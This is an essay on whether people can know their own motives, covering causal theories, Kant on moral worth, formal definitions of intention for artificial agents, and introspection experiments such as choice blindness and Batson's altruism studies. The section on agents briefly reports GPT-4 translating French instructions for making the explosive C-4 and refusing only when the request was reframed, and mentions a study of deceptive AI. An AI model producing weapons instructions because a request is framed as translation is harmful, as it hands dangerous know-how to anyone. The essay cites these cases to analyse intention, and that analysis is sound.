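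Another difficulty arises when one motive produces another. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) discusses an example, devised by critics of Halpern's theory, in which a gang's killing of a victim looks like ordinary overdetermination, but the theory counts only the gang leader as a cause of the death. The same could happen with a donor whose wish for a good reputation aroused his sense of duty, if either motive was then enough to make him give. Without the wish, he would have had neither motive and would have kept the money, but he would still have given without the sense of duty. Halpern's modified definition therefore counts only the wish for reputation as a cause, which is hard to accept if the sense of duty was real and strong enough on its own.

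The trainee's case is simpler if her drive influenced her only by making the families' need seem so important. Without the drive, the need would have impressed her less, and she would not have applied. She also would not have applied if the need had not impressed her. The drive and the need were both causes, so the drive does not rule out the reason she gives her friends.

### Moral worth and mixed motives

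Kant's grocer was honest only because honesty is good for trade. Another grocer might be honest from duty and also welcome the customers. *Kant on Moral Worth* (Simmons 1989) begins with a joke by Friedrich Schiller about a man who enjoys helping his friends and therefore doubts his own virtue. He is told to try despising them and then do his duty with aversion. The joke expresses a common worry that, for Kant, an action loses its moral worth if the agent also wanted to do it.

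In *What Kant might have said* (1979), Richard Henson replies that Kant could have meant two things by moral worth. One resembles a medal for bravery in battle, which a person earns only if duty prevailed without help from inclination. The other resembles a report that a soldier is fit for service. It requires that duty was present and would have been sufficient alone, whatever other motives the person had. The donor doesn't earn the medal at any threshold, because his wish for reputation also moved him to donate. He meets the fitness standard at thresholds 3 and 2 but not at 4.

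Barbara Herman objects that a sufficient motive of duty may still lead to right action only by luck. With a threshold of 2, the donor's motive of duty, which has strength 3, is sufficient when his reputation is not at stake. But if his colleagues despised the charity, his wish for reputation would count against giving with strength 2. The total would be 3 − 2 = 1, which is below the threshold, and he would keep his money. So he did the right thing partly because his colleagues happened to approve of the charity.

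Ferguson, in *Kant on Duty in the Groundwork*, describes Herman's alternative, on which an action has moral worth if duty is its primary motive. The agent may have other motives, as long as she does not act on them. Ferguson also reports Noa Latham's objection that it makes no sense to say that someone has several motives for an action but is moved by only one.

Preemption seems to answer Latham, at least in part. The man who reached for his wallet before he noticed his manager did care about his reputation, but that concern did not move him. Herman's distinction is harder to make sense of when both motives are active and their pulls add up. She could say that the man decided to give because it was right, and that the pull of reputation was no part of his decision. But then the calculation leaves out why he decided to give, which is what matters most to her.

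These views also differ in how hard they make it to recognise moral worth in oneself. On the medal view, a person has to know that no other motive helped, which is a great deal to know, whereas on the fitness-report view she needs to know only what she would have done from duty alone.

### Getting the result without the action

Researchers who study artificial agents have tried to define acting for a reason without assuming that anyone can look into the agent's mind. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) leave the agent's motive in place and imagine that she will get the result she wants whatever she does. On their definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome by her action if another action would be just as good for her once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Alice waters her plants so that they will grow, and if they were certain to grow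 anyway, she would not bother. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, but if the car were sure to burn anyway, he would still want the fire. So he intended to collect the money but not to destroy the car.

Overdetermination is a problem here too. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives an example in which Louis plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella, and either death would be reason enough. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. A simple test that checks one death at a time would therefore find that he intended neither. The remedy is to look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would remove his reason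 to plant the bomb. That set contains both deaths, so he intended both.

Ward and colleagues adopt this remedy. Formally, an agent follows a policy π, and they compare it with an alternative policy π′. She intended an outcome if it belongs to some set of outcomes Y for which

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with Y fixed as π would have made it,

and no smaller set would do. They also restrict Y to the circumstances in which the agent could make a difference. This corrects a fault they find in the definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, on which an agent can intend to bring about something she cannot influence.

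To apply the definition to the donor, we treat the threshold as the cost of giving. Suppose the cost is 1.9, so that giving is worth 5 − 1.9 = 3.1. Keeping the money would be worth 2 if his reputation were guaranteed, 3 if help for the flood victims were guaranteed, and 5 if both were. Keeping the money is at least as good as giving only with both guarantees, so he intended both results. This matches the result from the modified definition of causation. But if the cost is exactly 2, giving is worth 3, and keeping the money is just as good when only the victims' help is guaranteed. Looking good then no longer counts as something he intended. It is odd that such a small change in cost has this effect.

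This calculation assumes that a dutiful man wants the victims to get help. He may instead want to do his share, and help from somebody else would not satisfy that. Other motives do not aim at a result. The signer was moved by admiration, and it is hard to say what outcome would have satisfied that motive in advance. The definition therefore covers only the motives that are goals.

The answer can also depend on which alternative we compare the choice with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Another job would have paid the same and pleased his parents. He intended to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is the other job. Similarly, the trainee's wish to help people may explain why she left insurance, while her drive to take charge explains why she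 chose social work over the research post. If she reports only the wish to help, she may have given a good explanation of why she left insurance when her friends were asking why she didn't choose the research post.

### Would the agent have adapted?

To use this definition, an observer has to know what the agent believes and wants. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, on which an agent intended an outcome if she would act differently were that outcome guaranteed whatever she did. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent is robustly optimal, meaning that she would choose the best policy for her goals under every intervention, and departs from the alternative policy only when she strictly gains by it. People rarely meet both conditions. Suppose a woman set up a monthly donation for the tax relief, and the government then gave everyone the same relief whether or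 not they donated. If she never got round to cancelling the donation, the behavioural version would wrongly imply that tax relief had not been her reason.

However, the behavioural version can expose a mistaken guess about what an agent is after. Researchers trained a program to play the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. The program ran right and collected the coin, so it looked as if it wanted the coin. But when the researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, the program still ran to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. Another program, trained with coins in many places, went for the coin wherever it was.

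*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar idea to define an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rock exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider. The paper also describes a mouse on icy ground with a square on either side of it. The mouse moves the way it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the cheese were usually on the left and the mouse learned this, it would choose left.

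The method can also separate ends from means. The mouse responds to how slippery the ice is only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese. If its position no longer affected this, the mouse would stop responding to the ice. Similarly, if the donor wants a good reputation only because it may get him promoted, he should stop caring who sees him give once promotion no longer depends on his reputation.

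Kenton and colleagues prove that their method works under five assumptions. They assume that agents choose the best policy under every intervention and do not switch between equally good policies for no reason. They also assume that only decisions adapt in the way that marks an agent, and that experimenters can make any change they need and make the agents aware of it. The fifth assumption is that each agent's decisions and goals form a connected group, separate from those of other agents. This assumption fails when two agents share a goal, and the method then treats them as one. If a model leaves out an agent's real goal, the method may label a means to it as the goal. For example, a model that omitted the donor's wish to think well of himself might make helping flood victims look like his ultimate aim.

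*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the method because its result depends on how the modeller draws the model. The method finds an agent when the model includes extra variables describing how the ordinary ones depend on each other, but finds none in essentially the same model without them. The paper proposes measuring the degree of goal-directedness instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict.

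What we count as the agent can also depend on whether we include the process that made it. A thermostat would not adapt if the heater began to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they expected this, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. This suggests a test for Schopenhauer's lover, considered separately from the evolution that shaped him. If he would love her just as much after learning that they could not have children, reproduction is probably not his own motive.

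*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses a definition of intent from Ward and others, and describes it as behavioural rather than mentalistic. That definition may suit artificial agents, but a motive, as defined here, is a psychological state. A person's readiness to change her behaviour is evidence of her motive, but she may have the motive even if she is not very good at adapting her behaviour to it.

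### Where the numbers come from

Even if the donor never examines his motives, there can be a fact about what he would have done without the wish for reputation, just as there can be a fact about what he would approve of if he knew more. But he knows what he would have done only if he has good grounds for the numbers in the model.

Suppose he estimates these values by introspection. He feels that duty pulled with strength 3 and reputation with strength 2, and that his threshold was 3. He correctly calculates that duty was sufficient. In fact, duty pulled with strength 1 and reputation with strength 4. Both pairs add up to 5, so both fit the fact that he gave. If a wish to think well of himself produced his numbers, the calculation only repeats that bias and makes it look more rigorous. Imagining a collection where nobody is watching won't help much either, because the same wish can influence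 what he imagines himself doing.

The two sets of numbers do imply different behavior at an anonymous collection. He would give according to his own numbers, since 3 meets the threshold, but not according to the true ones, since 1 falls below it. If he remembers walking past the anonymous collection box last month, he has evidence that does not come from introspecting about his motives. A colleague who saw him walk past has the same evidence and less reason to explain it away. Experiments that vary whether a motive can operate use the same idea. This stops the regress, because nobody has to verify the donor's introspection before using his behavior as evidence.

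An anonymous gift would suggest that duty was sufficient, but not that the wish for reputation had no effect when his colleague came round. To find out whether reputation was also sufficient, we would need an occasion when it was his only motive for giving, such as a public appeal for a cause he thought worthless. We would also have to assume that his motives and his reluctance were much the same each time, which may be false if one of the collections came just after payday.

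It is also difficult to change one motive without changing anything else. Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken at face value, the behavioural version implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have inferred from the added words what the instructions were for, or that the words may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. An anonymous collection could mislead us similarly, because without a colleague in front of him, the donor may feel less dutiful as well as less anxious to impress.

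A lifelong drive is even harder to imagine away. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) points out that Halpern and Pearl's approach cannot deal with backtracking, or reasoning from a change to what would have had to be different earlier. An intervention would delete the trainee's drive on the day she applied and leave her earlier life as it was. But if she had never had the drive, she would probably have had a different childhood, different friends and perhaps no interest in social work. It is easier to keep her drive and ask whether she would still have applied if social workers had no say in how their clients live.

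## Experiments that change the cause and ask people why they acted

Psychologists can change small influences on small choices and then ask people why they chose as they did, though nobody can remove the trainee's drive to take charge and see whether she still applies. In the simplest design, the experimenter randomly divides people into groups and changes one thing for one group, such as a noise in the corridor. If the groups behave differently, the change had an effect. The experimenter compares this result with people's explanations, which can leave out an influence that made a difference or cite one that made none.

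This design avoids the regress, as the donor's anonymous collection does. But a comparison between groups shows only that the change affected at least one participant, so a participant who denies that it affected her may be right.

### The stocking study

In two consumer surveys described in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked passers-by which of four articles of clothing was the best quality. In one survey, 378 people compared four different nightgowns. In the other, 52 people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People tended to choose articles towards the right, and they chose the right-most stockings almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone said no.

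People don't always favor the item on the right. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists several studies in which they preferred the middle one, including studies of highlighter pens, chairs and chewing gum. But the stocking study's conclusion requires only that position affected the shoppers' choices in some way and that they failed to report it.

We can't tell from these results how many shoppers were wrong to deny that position affected their choice. Suppose the four pairs, from left to right, got 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the choices, which roughly fits the reported ratio. If position had no effect, each would have got about 25%. To get from even shares to these, at least 20 of every 100 shoppers would have to switch from the left half of the table to the right. So position may have changed the choices of only a fifth of the shoppers, in which case the rest were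 right to say it had not changed theirs, but it could also have affected many more.

The position of a pair of stockings on a table, like the rain that drove the petition signer under the awning, is a cause but not a motive, so a shopper who overlooks it has not overlooked a motive. Some research that Nisbett and Wilson review comes closer to motives. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress, such as a person who seems to be having a seizure in the next room, when more bystanders are present. They asked participants about this influence "every way we knew how", and the participants always denied it. The number of bystanders is not a motive either, but it probably works through one, such as a fear of looking foolish. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people may be highly motivated to deny that something so trivial affected whether they helped.

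Participants also cited factors that had made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson showed a documentary to 90 students, some of whom heard a power saw in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. In another study, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Of the students who read the description, 86% said it had increased the emotional impact of the story, but their average impact rating differed from that of the other students by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. If the description had raised the impact by even half a point for 86% of its readers, the difference would have been about 0.4.

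Nisbett and Wilson chose these situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, so the results don't show how often people are wrong in everyday life. But the researchers were no better than their participants at predicting which influences would matter. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that the students may have blamed the noise because they thought the experimenter expected them to.

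### Could an observer have guessed?

Nisbett and Wilson think people who explain their own behaviour mostly apply a general theory of what causes such behaviour. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that his worst enemies weren't at this one. If so, someone who wasn't there could explain his enjoyment about as well as he can.

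Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction. They asked women to read the file of a woman applying to be a counsellor in a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five facts about the applicant: whether she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, had been in a car accident, and was going to meet the reader. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw the file guessed how facts like these would influence them.

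| Rating | Correlation between participants' reports and observers' guesses | Correlation between participants' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no such relation. The participants' reports closely resembled the observers' guesses for all four ratings, but matched the actual effects only for intelligence. The observers' guesses about intelligence were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of introspective awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

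This is better evidence that people rely on shared theories than the stocking study is, because such theories explain people's correct reports as well as their mistakes. But each correlation compares only five averages, one for each fact, so the low correlations are not very precise. The averages also hide what individual women knew. Some participants must have been wrong, since otherwise the average reports would have matched the average effects. But one participant may have known that she always warms to clumsy people, which no observer could have guessed. Nisbett and Wilson allow for such knowledge but think it is rare.

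The result for intelligence is a problem for anyone who thinks that people never know why they judge as they do. The women were right, and if they used a theory that is reliable about such judgements, they may have met Hubacher Haerle's conditions for knowledge, though the knowledge wouldn't be introspective. A theory that everyone shares will be least helpful to someone like the trainee, whose drive is not one of the usual reasons for becoming a social worker.

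### Explaining a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch people giving explanations that could not be true. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons for the choice, but on three of these trials he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

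The participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at once. When Johansson and colleagues added everything people said in interviews afterwards, the figure rose to no more than 26%. People given unlimited time to choose noticed swaps more often than those given two or five seconds, but people shown dissimilar faces noticed them no more often than those shown similar ones.

Most participants explained a choice they had not made. Some cited a feature that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, so that feature could not have been the reason for their original choice. Independent raters found explanations for swapped faces as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations for the faces people had chosen.

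Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call this effect choice blindness and present it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. The method improves on the stocking study, in which nobody could tell which shoppers were mistaken. Johansson and colleagues also raise the possibility that confabulation is normal and that truthful reporting is what needs to be argued for. But the similarity between the two sets of explanations doesn't establish that most explanations are confabulated, only that people can't tell confabulated explanations from truthful ones by examining them.

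A participant who cites the dark hair has also made two mistakes. She is wrong about which face she chose, and as a result she is wrong about why. Still, if she had clearly remembered choosing the original face for a particular feature, she should have noticed when the face in front of her lacked it. Choice blindness suggests that people often keep no such memory of their reasons, at least when they take only a few seconds to choose between strangers' faces.

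### Did the participants really fail to notice?

Later studies, some of them by the same team, have found choice blindness with sounds, textures, tastes and smells, and in computerised versions of the task. More recently, researchers have disputed whether people who don't report a swap have failed to notice it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes two computerised experiments designed to test this. Each participant saw eight swaps. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs and reported 56% of the swaps at the time. In the second, 23 people chose between faces and reported 60%.

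These rates look very different from 13%, but people became more likely to speak up as the swaps went on. Only 10 of the 41 participants in the first experiment reported the first swap. But participants who stayed silent were not always fooled. After explaining the trick, the experimenters gave participants a sheet showing all the pairs and asked which ones had been swapped. In the first experiment, participants picked out 84% of the swaps and rarely picked a pair that had not been swapped. The ten people who had never reported a swap aloud picked out nearly seven of the eight on average. Nine of these ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing pictures they had not chosen.

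If those eight people knew what they were doing, they were playing along rather than confabulating, because people who confabulate believe what they say. Someone who invents a reason for a choice she knows she didn't make may still know why she made her real choice.

The sheet is not conclusive evidence that they had noticed at the time. A woman who sees both photographs again may think "I'd never have picked the car park over the lake", remember having to explain that choice, and only then realise that the photographs were swapped. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* mentions this kind of later inference as a limitation. It also reports that participants' pupils widened more after swaps than after ordinary trials, even when they said nothing, and interprets this as surprise. Another group found a similar widening in 2023 but attributed it to mental effort. Participants were also much worse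 at identifying swapped faces afterwards, picking out only 43%, so the results for colour photographs may not apply to the original study.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews had confirmed his participants were not merely afraid to say something odd was going on. They had also seen a convincing card trick, so they had less reason than people at a computer to suspect a technical fault.

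People may also doubt their own memory because they trust the experimenter. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues tested this with 77 students in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025). Halfway through a computerised version of the task, most of the students saw a fake error message and went for help. An actor playing the experimenter then fixed the problem either confidently or ineptly. On the next swap, 44% of the students who had met the inept experimenter clicked a button marked "I chose the other card", compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had seen no error. By the last swap, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

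The button was on the screen in every trial, so students could report a swap without accusing the experimenter to his face. They still reported only about one swap in five overall, which counts against the idea that embarrassment explains most of the unreported swaps. It is more likely that many students remembered their choice weakly and gave up that memory when a trustworthy source seemed to contradict it, which is often sensible.

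For the trainee, it matters whether people are better at noticing a change when they care about the choice. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites a study in which people caught almost every change to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam, but Marchant and colleagues cite another in which the personal relevance of the pictures made no difference. It would be hard to convince the trainee that she had chosen to stay in insurance, but remembering which career she chose is much easier than knowing why she chose it.

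### Split-brain patients

The most famous confabulations come from people whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain, to treat severe epilepsy. In most people the left half controls speech. Each half receives what the eyes see on the opposite side of centre and mainly controls the opposite hand. An experimenter can therefore show something to only one half of a patient's brain.

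In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a young patient known as P.S. a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, then asked him to pick related pictures from a set. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel, which goes with snow. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

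The half of his brain that produced this answer had no information about the snow. He gave an explanation that fitted what he could see, without hesitating or saying that he didn't know why he had picked the shovel. So a person can sincerely explain an action while the part of the brain that produces the explanation lacks access to the action's cause, and he may not notice anything wrong.

It is much less clear how often this happens in people with intact brains, because they have the connection that the surgeons cut. If P.S. had still had it, he would presumably have mentioned the snow. Few people have had this operation, and their years of severe epilepsy may also have changed how their brains worked. Gazzaniga believed that a similar process of interpretation goes on in everyone. That may be true, but the evidence has to come from people with intact brains, such as Nisbett and Wilson's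 shoppers.

### Looking inward a second time

The regress argument assumes that a person who doubts her first introspective judgement could respond by introspecting again. Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler (2007) studied something close to this in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, which investigated why people think they are less biased than others. When people assessed their own bias, they gave more weight to their thoughts and intentions than to their behaviour, but they did not do this when judging someone else. For example, a man who suspects himself of favouritism may search his mind for any wish to favour his friends, find none, and ignore the fact that he has just promoted three of them.

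Pronin and Kugler found that observers judged another person to be more biased than she judged herself, even after learning what she had been thinking. The difference is therefore not fully explained by people's inability to observe each other's thoughts. Participants also said that they should rely on introspection when assessing their own bias, but that their peers should not. This is the introspection illusion, and it makes further introspection seem more valuable than it is.

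Pronin and Kugler then taught some participants about the importance of unconscious processes, and thus the unreliability of introspection. These participants stopped claiming to be less biased than their peers. Their self-assessments improved because they applied a general fact they had been taught, not because they introspected further. The change does not show that they became better at identifying a particular bias or motive.

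Some of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments test, more roughly, whether people recognise a cause when they look again. In one, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then named things in various categories. Students who had memorised "ocean-moon", for instance, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, the word pairs raised the frequency of such answers from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the pairs in their first explanations, giving reasons such as Tide being the best-known detergent or their mother using it. When the experimenters asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect.

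Asking directly made students more willing to mention the word pairs, but it doesn't seem to have helped them tell when the pairs had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by an estimate of the number who had been influenced. If 20 students in 100 name Tide after learning the word pair, for example, and 10 in 100 name it without learning the pair, then the pair influenced about 10 of the first 100. For some words the result was 0%, because nobody reported an influence. For another it was 244%, so more than twice as many students reported an influence as had probably been influenced.

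An older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier had a similar result. He hung two cords from the ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach both, and asked people to tie them together. The solution was to hang a weight on one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Under persistent questioning, a little less than a third of them said that the hint had helped. But some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had shown to be useless. All of them said that this hint had helped and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

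People may introspect more accurately when an interviewer guides them back over a choice. Marchant and colleagues cite a 2013 choice-blindness study by Claire Petitmengin and others, in which people detected 33% of swaps under ordinary conditions and 80% after an "elicitation interview", which helps a person describe her experience in detail. This is encouraging, but the interviewer is another person with no stake in the answer, so the result doesn't show that people can correct their introspection alone. Detecting a swap also requires remembering what one chose, and a detailed interview could improve that memory without revealing why one chose it.

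### Is there anything to find?

Wilson later drew a moderately sceptical conclusion from research of this kind. In *Strangers to Ourselves* (2002), he holds that unconscious processes produce much of what people do, and that people construct a story about themselves to explain it. Hubacher Haerle calls this weak scepticism because it allows that people are sometimes right about their motives, particularly when they have deliberated. But an action can seem to come from deliberation when it did not. Hubacher Haerle points out that if this happens often enough, even true beliefs about motives will be true only by luck, so weak scepticism also implies that people do not know their motives.

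The psychologist Nick Chater goes further in *The Mind is Flat* (2018). He says that people's true motives are impossible to uncover, "not because they are difficult to find, but because there is nothing to find". He compares interpreting real people's motives to interpreting those of fictional characters. Readers can argue about why Anna Karenina threw herself under the train, but there is no hidden fact about her psychology, beyond what Tolstoy wrote, that would settle the matter.

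The experiments give this view only limited support. A mismatch between people's explanations and the causes of their choices does not by itself show whether they have no motives to report or fail to find the motives they have. In choice blindness experiments, people explain a face swapped for the one they chose as fluently as a face they did choose, and there is some evidence that they go on to prefer it. This may seem to favour Chater, but Johansson and colleagues also recorded explanations that fitted only the original choice. A participant might say that she had chosen a woman for her smile while holding a photograph of a woman who looked solemn. She seems to have kept some trace of what had attracted her.

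Chater's view is also more plausible for some choices than for others. Someone who picks one of two unfamiliar faces in two seconds may have no motive beyond wanting to answer the question. It doesn't follow that the trainee had no motive to discover for her decision, which took her months and affected how she treated her clients for years afterwards.

### Must an action have one true motive?

Hubacher Haerle argues that the sceptics rely on a mistake he calls "the myth of the one true motive". They find an influence that people did not report, such as position, and conclude that the reported motive played no part. This would follow only if an action could have just one cause. As the man who gave £20 to the flood appeal shows, two motives can each contribute to an action, and so can an influence that is not a motive.

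Suppose a shopper says she chose the right-hand stockings because they looked the nicest. Hubacher Haerle describes two ways she could be right even though position influenced her. Both the stockings' position and their look may have contributed to her choice. Or their position may have made them look nicer to her, and she chose them for their look. He thinks the evidence fits these accounts as well as it fits the sceptic's account that she made up the reason afterwards.

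Hubacher Haerle makes a similar point about an example of Wilson's. A woman orders a chicken sandwich because it is healthier than a burger, without realising that an earlier encounter with a very overweight person has made her think about her own weight. Hubacher Haerle says that her explanation is incomplete, like every explanation, but not false. This seems right, and the same is true of the trainee's explanation if her drive worked by making the families' need vivid to her.

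However, the shopper may still be wrong about why she chose her stockings. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people may have been shopping around, passing over the first articles they saw in favour of later ones. If so, the right-hand stockings need not have looked any nicer to her before she chose them. An experimenter could test this by asking shoppers to rate each pair before choosing. If they rated the right-hand pair no higher than the others but still chose it more often, it would be much harder to believe that they chose it for its looks.

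The power saw and the messy crib are more difficult for Hubacher Haerle, because the participants cited influences that had no detectable effect. He could reply that the readers' distress was overdetermined, since the description of the crib did upset them but the drowning would have upset them just as much without it. But that would not make the students' claim true, because they said that the description had *increased* the impact of the story, and the comparison suggests that it made almost no difference.

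Hubacher Haerle mentions the studies' small samples and outdated statistics, though he knows of no failed replications. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study confuse the process of deciding with its causes, and introspection with reasoning or memory. A shopper might accurately notice herself hesitating between two pairs and then choosing one, even if she has no idea why she chose it. The study gives no reason to deny this, because the interviewers questioned shoppers only afterwards and asked only for their reasons. But this argument defends introspection only by limiting what we can learn from it. Someone who wants to know her motives wants to know why she chose, and correctly observing herself choosing would not help her much.

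Hubacher Haerle concedes that his argument does not work for choice blindness. A participant who chose the blonde cannot have done so even partly because of the dark hair of the woman in the wrong photograph. He thinks the argument covers Gazzaniga's studies, but P.S. seems to be in the same position as the choice-blindness participants. The half of his brain that mainly controls the left hand had not seen the claw, so the thought of a chicken shed probably did not help cause him to choose a shovel with that hand.

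He replies differently to the choice blindness results, arguing that they may not generalise because experimenters deliberately trick their participants, and people rarely meet such tricks in ordinary life. This reply only partly succeeds. Suppose a bank manager tests whether a cashier checks banknotes by slipping her a forgery, and she accepts it. She can't defend herself by saying that forgeries are rare, because the manager has learned that she doesn't check, or doesn't check well. Similarly, the card trick may reveal that people normally explain their choices by looking at what they seem to have chosen and thinking of something good about it.

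Because forgeries are rare, nearly all the notes the cashier accepts are genuine, even though she hardly looks at them. Similarly, a person who explains her choices by looking for attractive features in what she chose may usually be right, because she is usually looking at the thing she actually chose, and those features may well be what attracted her. Choice-blindness experiments cannot show how often such explanations are right, because nobody knows why the participants preferred the faces they originally picked.

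## Experiments that compare stated motives with patterns of choice

To find out why people prefer one thing to another, a researcher can vary the options and watch how their choices change. Two motives that lead to the same choice in one situation often lead to different choices in another. A man who goes to the market for the vegetables should stay at home when the vegetables are poor, whereas a man who goes to see the stallholder should go anyway. By tracking when each man goes, the researcher can tell their motives apart without asking them to introspect. She can then ask them why they go and compare their answers with what they did.

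### An excuse to sit elsewhere

Melvin Snyder, Robert Kleck and colleagues (1979), in *Avoidance of the Handicapped*, used this idea to study a motive that few people would admit to. They asked students to watch a film and give their opinion of it. The students could sit in either of two places, each with a screen and someone already there. Both of these people worked for the experimenters, and one wore a metal leg brace. When the two screens showed the same film, 58% of the students sat beside the person with the brace. When they showed different films, only 17% did.

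If both screens show the same film, a student who takes the seat away from the person with the brace seems to be avoiding a disabled person, but if the films differ, she can say she preferred the other film. One film's popularity can't explain the result, because the experimenters varied which film played beside that person.

Politeness might explain some of the drop, but not all of it. Students who had no excuse may have sat beside the disabled person to be polite, and different films may have freed students to choose by film instead. But if students had chosen only by film, about half of them should have ended up beside the disabled person.

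It is less clear why they wanted to sit elsewhere. Some may have disliked disabled people, while others may have worried about saying the wrong thing or seeming to stare. The experiment also doesn't show whether the students knew their own motives. A student who says she likes slapstick may be deceiving the experimenter, or she may believe it. A second experiment in the same paper gave a similar result, but the groups were small, so the percentages are imprecise.

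### Escaping another person's distress

The psychologist Daniel Batson used a similar method to test whether people ever help others for the others' sake. Someone who sees a stranger in pain may want the stranger's pain to stop, or may just want to stop being upset by it. Helping would satisfy either wish, but walking away would satisfy only the second, so Batson varied how easy it was to walk away.

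In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981), Batson and colleagues had 44 women students watch a young woman called Elaine apparently receiving electric shocks. Elaine looked distressed, and the experimenter asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place. Some students expected to watch only the first two rounds of shocks, so they could refuse without having to watch the rest. The others expected to watch every round. Batson also led half the students to believe that Elaine's values and interests were like their own, and the other half to believe that hers were very different, because he expected people to feel more for someone like themselves. The table gives the percentage who offered to take Elaine's place.

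| | Escape was easy | Escape was difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% | 82% |

When they could easily leave, most of the students who thought Elaine was different from them left without helping her, as if they wanted to end their own discomfort. The students who thought she was similar to them helped her whether or not they could easily leave, and Batson concluded that they wanted to help Elaine for her own sake.

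Miho Toi and Batson (1982) found a similar pattern with a less dramatic kind of help in *Evidence That Empathy Is a Source of Altruistic Motivation*. Students heard an interview with Carol, who had missed classes after breaking both legs in a car accident. Among those who expected never to meet her, 71% of the students who had tried to imagine her feelings offered to go over the lecture notes with her, compared with 33% of those who had tried to focus objectively on the facts of her situation. But when Batson's group later described the shocks as clearly painful, even participants who felt a lot of sympathy tended to leave if they easily could.

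The main objection is that people who walk away from Elaine may still feel bad. A student might expect to feel guilty on the way home, or she might feel sad about Elaine and hope that helping will cheer her up. Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued for the second explanation in *Empathy-Based Helping* (1987). They found that sympathetic participants became less helpful if they believed that a drug had made their mood unchangeable, so helping could not improve it. Batson's group replied with an experiment in which participants expected to watch a film that would cheer them up whether or not they helped. The sympathetic ones still helped more than the others.

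Each of these experiments tests one selfish motive for helping by giving people another way to satisfy it. If they still help, that motive was probably not their main one. But experimenters can only test motives that somebody has thought of, and there may be others.

### Which of them had the motive?

Like the stocking study, these experiments do not show which individuals the change affected. If 83 of 100 students sit away from the disabled person when the films differ, about 50 of them may have wanted to see the film they chose. Any one of the 83 can say "I wanted to see that film", and the experiment can't show that she is wrong.

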